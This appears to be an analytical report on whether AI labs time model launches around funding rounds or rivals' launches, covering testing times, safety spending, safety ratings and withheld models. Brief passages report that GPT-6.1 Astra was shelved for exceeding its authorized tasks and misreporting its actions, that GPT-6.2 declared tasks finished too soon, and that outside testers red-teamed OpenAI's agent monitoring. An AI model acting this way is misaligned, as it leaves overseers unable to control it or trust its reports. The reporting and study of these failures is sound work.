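| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | – | GPT-5.1, 6 days earlier | Rival |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Deal with Microsoft and Nvidia, 6 days earlier | Gemini 3 Pro, 6 days earlier | Tie |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $110 billion round, about 11 weeks later | Opus 4.5, 17 days earlier | Rival |
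| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $30 billion round, 7 days later | GPT-5.3-Codex, same day | Rival |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | $110 billion round, about 3 weeks later | Opus 4.6, same day | Rival |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | – | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 14 days earlier | Rival |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | $110 billion round, about a week earlier | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 days earlier | Funding |
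| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | $65 billion round, in May | GPT-5.5, 7 days later | Rival |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Close of the spring round, about 3 weeks earlier | Opus 4.7, 7 days earlier | Rival |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Draft S-1, 4 days later | GPT-5.6 Sol, in June | Funding |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Draft S-1, 8 days earlier | GPT-5.6 Sol, same month | Unclear |
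| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Draft S-1, by early June | Fable 5, same month | Unclear |
| 1 Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Public S-1, 8 weeks later | GPT-6 Astra, same month | Rival |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Talks on a new round, same month | Fable 5.1, same month | Unclear |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | – | GPT-6 Astra, in September | Rival |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | IPO, 10 days later | Gemini 4 Carbon, next day | Rival |
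| 10 Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | – | Fable 5.2, previous day | Rival |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $11 billion received, 11 days earlier | Gemini 4 Carbon, 7 days earlier | Rival |

*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) gives the date of OpenAI's latest launch, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give the release date of Fable 5.1. Deutscher dates GPT-5.6 Sol only to June, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) dates GPT-6 Astra only to September.

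Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, more than the table suggests. It gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and Carbon on 28 October, then launched Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, both adapted from Carbon.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, 11 of the 15 launches have a clear nearest event, which is a rival's launch in nine cases and a funding event in two. This split is close to what random dates would give, so it is weak evidence that the labs respond more to rivals than to their own finances. Each lab faced about a dozen rival launches and only four to six funding events of its own, so a launch on a random day would be nearer to a rival's about 70% of the time, or in roughly eight cases out of 11.

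### What chance alone would produce

A better method is to ask how many launches fall shortly before a funding event, and how many would do so by luck. Imagine a lab with 12 launches and four funding events in a year. Mark the 14 days before each event. The four windows cover 56 days, or 15% of the year, so about two of the 12 launches should fall inside them even if the lab ignores its fundraising completely. If launches are independent of each other, the probability that exactly k fall inside is

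12! / (k!(12 − k)!) × 0.153ᵏ × 0.847¹²⁻ᵏ

| Launches inside the windows | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 5 or more | 3% |

Three launches before funding events would be unremarkable. Five would be hard to put down to luck.

The table lists six Anthropic launches in 2026, up to 5 December. Four funding events in that period have known dates: the $30 billion round on 12 February, the draft S-1 on 1 June, the public S-1 on 26 October and the start of trading on 19 November. Their windows cover 17% of the 339 days, so about one launch would be expected to fall inside them by chance. Three did, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2. Three or more would do so by chance about 6% of the time. Adding a window for the $65 billion round in May raises that probability to as much as 11%, and the window includes no further launches, whatever the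 round's exact date.

OpenAI also had six launches and four funding events: the announcement of its big round in late February, the close of that round at the end of March, its draft S-1, and the $11 billion it received on 6 November. Again, one launch should fall inside the windows by chance. None clearly did, though GPT-5.6 Sol could have if it came out in the first days of June, just before the draft filing. A lab that ignored its fundraising when choosing release dates would have no launches inside the windows about a third of the time.

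The lab with plenty of cash shows some bunching of launches before funding events, while the lab that is burning cash shows none. This is the opposite of what the cash explanation predicts. Across both labs, three launches fall inside the windows, compared with about two expected by chance. Chance alone would produce three or more at least a third of the time.

Anthropic's three cases also look weaker when examined individually. It had signed terms with its lead investors by the end of December at a valuation of $350 billion. When the round closed in February, a week after Opus 4.6, the valuation was $380 billion, which is the earlier $350 billion plus the $30 billion raised. The model may have helped to triple the size of the round, but it apparently didn't change the price. Anthropic submitted its draft S-1 confidentially in June, so public investors couldn't read it, and a launch four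 days earlier could hardly have improved their reaction to it.

The IPO is a better candidate. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary savers. Those buyers are more likely to notice a new model than a footnote in a filing. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1, in time for the sale. If Anthropic had waited 84 days, as it did between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the model would have arrived on 24 November, five days after trading began. But the gaps between Anthropic's Opus models have ranged from 42 to 73 days, so a 15-day difference is well within the company's normal variation.

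A regular release schedule alone can explain many of these dates. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Opus 5 model, details here* notes that Opus 5 arrived in July, about two months after the previous Opus, in line with Anthropic's usual cadence. No funding event occurred near that release. The table omits Opus 5 because Fable 5 was already stronger; including it would raise the probability of Anthropic's result from 6% to 9%.

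### How far to trust the calculation

The test is weak because it covers only six launches. If Anthropic doubled its rate of launching in the two weeks before a funding event, three or more of the six launches would fall in those periods just 31% of the time. A real but moderate habit of launching before fundraising would usually go undetected in a single year of data.

An analyst could also influence the count by choosing which launches and investments to include. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version for security work, on 5 November, the day before investors wired the $11 billion, but it isn't in the table because it is a specialist model. Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI on the day GPT-5.2 came out, but that investment is below the $10 billion threshold. Including both the model and the Disney deal would give OpenAI two launches within a day of new money.

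The date of a funding round is uncertain. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, had described the talks by 16 September. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* says they followed Altman's statement that the company wouldn't go public that year. The first money came in November, and EconoTimes' *Investor Doubts Complicate OpenAI’s $20 Billion Financing Round* still described the round as incomplete on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra may belong inside a funding window if the important moment is when investors begin to form their opinion, and GPT-6.2 may if it is when the round ends.

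The formula treats launches as independent, but a lab rarely launches two flagship models within days of each other. A good model can also cause a funding round, so even a clear cluster of launches before funding events would not show whether labs timed the launches to raise money or the models attracted it.

The same method can test whether OpenAI reacts to rivals' launches. The days within a week of a launch by Anthropic or Google cover about 35% of the 400-day period. Six OpenAI launches have exact dates, so about two should fall on those days by chance. Four did, which has a probability of about 11%. However, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 both came exactly seven days after a rival's model, so a six-day limit would reduce the count to two, no better than chance.

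### Labs with different sources of money

OpenAI launched eight of the models in the table, Anthropic seven and Google four. That order fits the cash explanation, since OpenAI needs cash the most and Google the least. But Anthropic, whose customers have covered its running costs since spring 2026, launched only one fewer model than OpenAI.

The order also disappears in the autumn. From September to early December, each of the three launched two new top models. Before that, Google had gone almost eight months between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, though it kept releasing cheaper models. Its finances can't explain the change of pace, because Google could pay its bills throughout. A simpler explanation is that a new generation of models happened to be ready in October, and perhaps also that Google wanted to catch up with Fable 5 and GPT-6.

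Google's releases can also affect when labs with less money release their models. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes the release of Gemini 3 as the start of a flurry of releases that included Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3, which is too soon for Anthropic to have built a frontier model in response, so at most it moved the launch date of a model that was nearly ready.

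If the need for cash affected release dates, labs should also slow down after closing a large round. Anthropic took 73 days to get from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, raised $30 billion a week later, and then took 70 days to reach Opus 4.7. It sped up after raising $65 billion in May, releasing Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8. OpenAI did slow down after its spring round, as the cash explanation predicts. Its first five models in the table came out over 162 days, an average of 40 days apart, and the next three took 208 days, an average of 69 days each.

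The slowdown may have another cause. Anthropic went 84 days between releasing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that same summer, while the US government was deciding how to vet frontier models. The government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch, and customers did not get it back until 1 July. The summer gap at both labs looks more like a response to the government's actions than a result of either lab's finances.

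Frequent launches aren't necessarily careless. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) reports four Claude 5 models in less than two months and describes a general shift from blockbuster launches to rapid, smaller improvements. A lab that releases small upgrades may need less testing for each, but it also has more chances to miss a problem.

Safe Superintelligence, which has investors but no product, had no launches. This counts against a crude version of the valuation explanation, in which any large bet on future dominance pushes a lab to release early. Such a bet may do so only when investors judge the lab by its products. Investors can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and growth every month, but they have no such basis for judging Safe Superintelligence.

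While its founder's hedge fund paid for it, DeepSeek could delay a release. After its R1 model shook markets in January 2025, many people expected a successor within months. The Information reported that June that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with the new model's performance and was holding it back. The Financial Times later blamed part of the delay on trouble training it on Chinese chips. A lab that had to meet its payroll from sales, or defend a share price, might have launched it anyway. DeepSeek took outside money in June 2026, so researchers will eventually be able to compare the same founder under two kinds of funding, which they can't do with any other lab, but half a year is too short for that comparison.

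### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Gemini 3 appeared, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was in a "code red". The Information and the Wall Street Journal described his memo. ChatGPT needed to become faster, more reliable and better suited to each user, and Altman encouraged staff to move temporarily to that work. To free them, OpenAI would postpone other projects:

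- advertising
- AI agents for shopping and for health
- Pulse, a personal assistant that prepares a daily briefing for the user

Advertising and shopping were obvious ways for OpenAI to earn money from the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI delayed both to defend its position against Google, even though it spent $21 billion more than it took in that year. A company that urgently needed cash by the next quarter would be unlikely to delay those projects.

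The sums were small, however. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February, so the delay lasted about two months. OpenAI later expected advertisements to bring in $1 billion a year, and at that rate the delay cost it around $170 million. Investors valued the company at about $500 billion at the time, so the delay was justified if it protected just 0.03% of that valuation. Even if cash was so short that a dollar was worth $1.70 to the company, the break-even point was only 0.06%. The decision shows that OpenAI put its competitive position ahead of a small amount of early revenue, but it isn't evidence of what the company would do if billions of dollars were at stake.

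A manager interested only in cash might have made the same choice. Most of OpenAI's $13 billion of revenue in 2025 came from people and companies already paying for its products. Losing 8% of that revenue to Google would have cost the company as much as a full year of advertising brought in.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason for launching that week, and that the model had been in development for many months. Both accounts can be true, since a company can spend months building a model and still cut the last few weeks of work. The employees were reportedly concerned about the model's quality, and the Journal's account doesn't indicate that OpenAI dropped a safety test.

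GPT-5.2 is the best-documented case of a launch under pressure from a rival, but the seven-day test above misses it because it was released 23 days after Gemini 3.

Launches seem to bring in money. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after GPT-5.6 Sol came out in June, by Brockman's account. OpenAI's other products, including its coding tools, also helped. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz links partly to users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. A lab short of cash therefore has good reason to want a strong new model soon and to avoid releasing a weak one.

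### Reports of shortened testing in 2024 and 2025

Employees and outside testers sometimes reveal how long a lab tested a model. OpenAI said it spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023. Later accounts describe much shorter periods.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week that May. Employees complained that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, though it wasn't the best way to do them.

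OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of that event, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. But the assessment OpenAI published in August rated the model's persuasiveness as a medium risk, within the company's limit for release. If the Journal is right about the motive, OpenAI timed the launch around a rival's event, which could fit either a need for revenue or a concern for valuation.

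In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, and was giving some testers less than a week to check o3, its next reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. Testers also complained that they often worked on early versions of a model, which OpenAI changed before release.

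OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the early versions were basically identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on tests that someone has already designed, but it helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought of, which is where the two months mattered for GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks with o3 and described its evaluation as relatively short.

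The timing of these complaints fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI hurried because it needed cash. On 31 March 2025, less than two weeks before the Financial Times article, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round, then the largest ever by a private technology company. But it was due to receive only $10 billion at first, and the later payments depended partly on a corporate restructuring, so it had somewhat less cash available than the announcement suggested. The people who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition for the hurry.

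Google drew a similar complaint that spring for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report. It published one some weeks later and said the first release had been experimental. A late report doesn't prove that Google did less testing, but when customers began using the model, outsiders had no way to tell whether it had. Google had no shortage of money at the time.

### What is known about testing in 2026

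Little is public about how long the labs tested their 2026 models, but GPT-6.2 offers one clue. Early testers found that it got stuck in loops and declared tasks finished too soon, and Keverenge reports that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. That may well be a fair defense of the product, but it also means that OpenAI was still changing the model shortly before launch. Any outside test finished before then applied to a slightly different model, a problem testers also complained about in 2025.

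Money may have shaped this launch in another way. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with less computing, at a lower cost to businesses. A company with large losses and slowing sales has good reason to want such a model, but so does one simply trying to win customers from Anthropic.

Some labs now release a model to a small group first, and the wait before general release is a rough measure of caution. Google waited 13 days between giving Gemini 4 Argon to selected users and selling it to everyone, and 13 days again with Carbon. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies on 7 April but held it back from the public, and launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, 63 days later. Anthropic said Fable 5 had safeguards that passed queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model.

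For Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic launched the public and restricted versions on the same day. The drop from 63 days to none happened while Anthropic had more cash than ever, and it may not reflect growing haste, because Anthropic had already built the main safeguards for Fable 5 and could reuse them. Launch dates also don't show how long a lab spent on internal tests before the restricted phase, or whether it held back finished models, as Anthropic reportedly did with Metis.

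The start of a restricted phase can itself be a release. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in August the company opened a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.6 to approved defenders only. If more of the riskiest models go to a few chosen users first, or never leave the lab, the public launch date will become a less reliable guide to when a lab began taking the risk.

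## What do labs spend on safety, and what revenue have they given up for it?

Labs spend money on staff and compute for safety, and they sometimes turn down revenue for it by withholding a model or refusing a customer. A model's launch date doesn't show how much the lab spent on making it safe.

### Safety budgets

US accounting rules don't require a company to list safety as a separate cost, so companies usually include it in research and development. Anthropic describes itself in its S-1 as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI has the same legal form. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. The law doesn't set a minimum budget for that purpose.

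Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a rare figure for how much compute a lab uses for safety. Safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI models used about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since models also do safety research.

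The 6% excludes compute used to serve customers. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and earned $2.08 for every dollar of compute, so its compute cost about $5.6 billion. If half of that went to research, and 6% of that half went to safety, then safety compute cost about $170 million that quarter, or 1.4% of revenue. The research share is a guess, and the total excludes salaries. The 6% also covers a single week, which may be unusual because one large training run can shrink every other item's share. Anthropic estimated the 6% itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators inside the company monitor such figures.

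Counts of safety staff are becoming a less informative measure of how much safety research a lab does. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A lab could therefore do more safety research with fewer people. Headcounts were more informative in August 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of people at the company working on the long-term dangers of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

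In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At that rate, $10 billion of monitored training would need another $2 billion of compute. Anthropic saw no need for a pause. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) suggests that OpenAI was somewhat behind on monitoring. When outside researchers began testing the company's system, it didn't yet cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

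### Why the figures are hard to compare

Some work makes a model both safer and easier to sell. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on human preferences, partly as a safety technique. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT later that year. A lab could reasonably count the cost of this work as safety spending or as product development.

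Suppose a lab spends 4% of its research compute on detecting hidden goals in its models and 8% on training them to follow instructions. It could honestly report spending either 4% or 12% on safety, depending on whether it counts the instruction training.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose strictly counting such cases as capability work when in doubt, because a company that faces a limit on capability work has a reason to relabel it. They note that counting everything a lab does as capability work would be simpler but would leave no separate allowance for safety research. A lab that estimates its own safety share doesn't have to follow this rule, so Anthropic's 6% and another lab's figure could differ just because they sorted their work differently.

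### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to find, within four years, a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. The promise didn't cover compute OpenAI secured later. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total in 2024 and 2.5% in 2026.

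The team apparently never received anything close to its share. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, just after the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote that his team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

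Such a promise commits a fixed share of compute to safety before the lab knows how well the research will work. In Gan's model of how a lab divides its compute, the lab loses little by committing early, unless safety work also advances capabilities. Keeping the promise was harder because advanced chips were scarce, and any chip the team used couldn't train or run a product.

OpenAI was losing money at the time but wasn't close to running out. Microsoft had agreed to invest about $10 billion in early 2023, and a year later investors were buying employees' shares at a valuation above $80 billion. The broken promise shows that OpenAI put products first, but not whether it wanted them mainly for their revenue or for their effect on its valuation.

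### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade labs on their safety practices. The table shows each lab's grades from two editions of the institute's AI Safety Index, alongside how the lab covered its costs in 2025.

| Lab | July 2025 | December 2025 | Main source of money in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Investors and customers |
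| OpenAI | C | C+ | Investors and customers |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | Parent company |
| xAI | D | D | Investors and lenders |
| Meta | D | D | Its own advertising business |
| DeepSeek | F | D | Its founder's hedge fund |

Google came third, and Meta and DeepSeek came last, whereas all three should have ranked highest if a shortage of cash were the main cause of carelessness. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest in July 2025, with 35% and 33%. It gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%, so the two raters disagreed about which of these two rich companies was safer.

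The grades depend heavily on what a lab publishes, such as test results and safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to businesses that ask for these documents, so the need to win customers may have improved their grades. The institute's experts also graded plans for controlling AI smarter than people, which customers have little reason to ask about. No company got better than a D for those plans in either edition.

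### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from the public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). He thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

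Counting all four months overstates the revenue given up, because any lab needs some time to test a new model. A better measure is the 63 days between the restricted launch of Mythos Preview in April and the public launch of Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was about $3.9 billion a month. If, for illustration, a public Mythos model had raised revenue by 20%, the delay would have cost about $1.6 billion, more than two years of spending on safety compute at the rate estimated above.

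Anthropic could afford the delay. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, after an operating loss of $8.1 billion that year. It raised another $30 billion in February. The $1.6 billion was 0.4% of its $380 billion valuation. If investors didn't mind the delay, it was worthwhile for shareholders as long as the safeguards cut the risk of ruining the company by more than 0.4 percentage points.

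Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's valuation rose to $965 billion in May, while the model was still unavailable to the public. Investors knew from the restricted launch that Anthropic had the model, and the company's sales were growing very quickly. The cost of delay (g) may therefore have been close to zero, because a lab can prove that it is ahead without selling its best model to everyone.

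The actual loss of revenue may also have been small. Anthropic was short of compute after the success of its coding tool, Claude Code, so serving a large new model to everyone would have left less compute for its existing customers. Its revenue for the quarter beat the $10.9 billion projection it had given investors, which Augment cites, but Anthropic may have already allowed for the delay in that forecast.

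Anthropic's lost lead is harder to dismiss. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, Mythos's lead over GLM lasted about eight months, and Anthropic sold Mythos to almost nobody for half of that time. Neither short-term revenue nor speculative valuation explains the delay particularly well, but the delay is weak evidence against both explanations because Anthropic had cash, little spare compute and investors who already knew about the model.

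### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to agree that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". The refusal put revenue at stake for a stated safety reason, but it offers little evidence of how thoroughly Anthropic tests its models, because it concerned how a customer could use a finished model.

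Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue per year. The supply-chain label put much more revenue at risk, because it could drive away other companies that do business with the military. In March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was asking the court to block those actions, so it had a reason to give a high estimate.

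A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals court panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company still warns investors of "significant reputational harm" whoever wins.

Some investors thought the refusal was bad business. They complained that Amodei wouldn't listen even to experienced technology executives about the conflict, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information. One investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive. These complaints are evidence that investors saw a real cost and that Amodei accepted it anyway.

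The refusal also brought benefits. Anthropic's Claude app topped Apple's list of free apps in the United States within days, and the company's total revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and said it had kept similar limits. Nobody knows how many customers Anthropic would have had without the dispute, but the damage did not stop its growth.

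Anthropic had just raised $30 billion when it refused, so on a strict reading of the cash explanation, it could afford to give up revenue on principle. The valuation explanation fits this case less well, because a lab concerned mainly with its share price would be unlikely to pick a public fight with the US government months before an IPO unless it expected to gain more customers than it lost.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

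OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized tasks and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion from investors at the time.

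Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI little revenue. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna only weeks before. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, so customers waited an extra two and a half to seven weeks for a new flagship, depending on the planned October date. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5%, the company lost $0.1 billion to $0.3 billion in revenue, less than 1% of the cash it expected to burn that year.

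Under the release rule, even a lab short of cash would give up $0.3 billion of revenue for a small reduction in its risk of ruin. With the value of cash (λ) at 1.7, that loss is equivalent to $0.5 billion, or 0.04% of a $1,250 billion valuation, so the cancellation is justified if it reduces the risk of ruin by more than 0.04 percentage points. The case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would resist pressure for cash if a delay cost it several billion dollars.

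The cancellation is a better test of the valuation explanation because OpenAI disappointed investors in the middle of a funding round. OpenAI later cut the valuation it sought by $150 billion, probably mostly because of its lower sales forecast and the fall in AI shares. But if the cancellation caused just 1% of that cut, it lowered the valuation by $1.5 billion, at least five times the estimated lost revenue.

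OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to be cautious. GPT-6.1 was meant to work longer without human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Business customers would soon have noticed both faults, and a bad launch might have worried investors more than a cancelled one. OpenAI also announced its decision the day before AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. It deserves some credit for acting on its own test results, but the decision would have been harder if the model had been dangerous only to people who weren't its customers.

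### Amodei's list of sacrifices

Anthropic's chief executive claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. In October, he had listed nine examples from the past year in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The table lists a likely loss and a possible benefit for each example.

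| Decision | Likely cost | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political opposition, some paperwork | Rivals must follow the same rules |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Customers in biology | Lower risk of a disaster |
| Delaying Mythos | Perhaps $1.6 billion and part of its lead | Time to find compute |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on regulation | Political opposition | Influence over new rules |
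| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Up to $200 million directly, possibly billions more | Publicity and new users |
| Supporting limits on chip exports | Political opposition | Weaker Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Fewer chances for rivals to copy its models |
| Publishing detailed safety reports | Staff time, ammunition for critics | Trust from business customers |
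| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Up to $75 billion at the listing price | Goodwill |

The gift is worth $75 billion if it is 5% of the whole company. It would be by far the largest item, but it dilutes shareholders and doesn't reduce revenue. The China figure comes from an Anthropic executive, who told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the ban would cost the company sales in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

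Several of the other decisions also hurt Anthropic's competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning about risks just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. A warning that helps the company giving it is poor evidence of sacrifice, even if the company sincerely believes it.

The biology filters are more convincing evidence that a lab has given up revenue for safety. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The filters mostly protect people who will never pay the company, and Anthropic keeps losing customers as long as the filters are in place.

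Amodei also wants Anthropic to set off a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits who join because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down why. If this works as well as he thinks, safety measures would recover part of their cost by attracting talented people, though only when outsiders can see them.

But Anthropic also disclosed that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms or policies, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, probably more than the Mythos delay cost. Some outside experts think much of it came from companies training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop such copying,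 so it may have trouble catching these customers in time.

Calvin's own list has nine criticisms, including $500 billion of compute deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy use of compute to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slower pace. Both lists can be accurate, because a lab can turn down revenue from some customers while still raising its capabilities as fast as possible.

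Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who often criticizes Anthropic, accepts that the nine decisions were expensive, but adds in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term cost and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks the S-1 plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. If so, the company stresses its sacrifices to the public and its ordinary business sense to investors, as a lab that cared about its valuation would. But lawyers shape every S-1, and a cautious lawyer would avoid promising to give up profits.

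Amodei seems to have been willing to accept financial costs for safety before Anthropic existed. According to 凤凰网, his safety team at OpenAI worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach AGI, and this delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by months. OpenAI had far less money then than it or Anthropic has now.

### Weaker promises

Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms and held back Mythos. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause training if its safety measures didn't keep up with its models' capabilities. The third version, from 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

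Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear than it had hoped and that it couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In return, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks from its models. Mowshowitz notes that METR later questioned one report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

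Anthropic kept a weaker promise to delay development if it both led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In a close race, perhaps no lab can be sure it leads, so this condition might never apply. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot check whether a company believes this.
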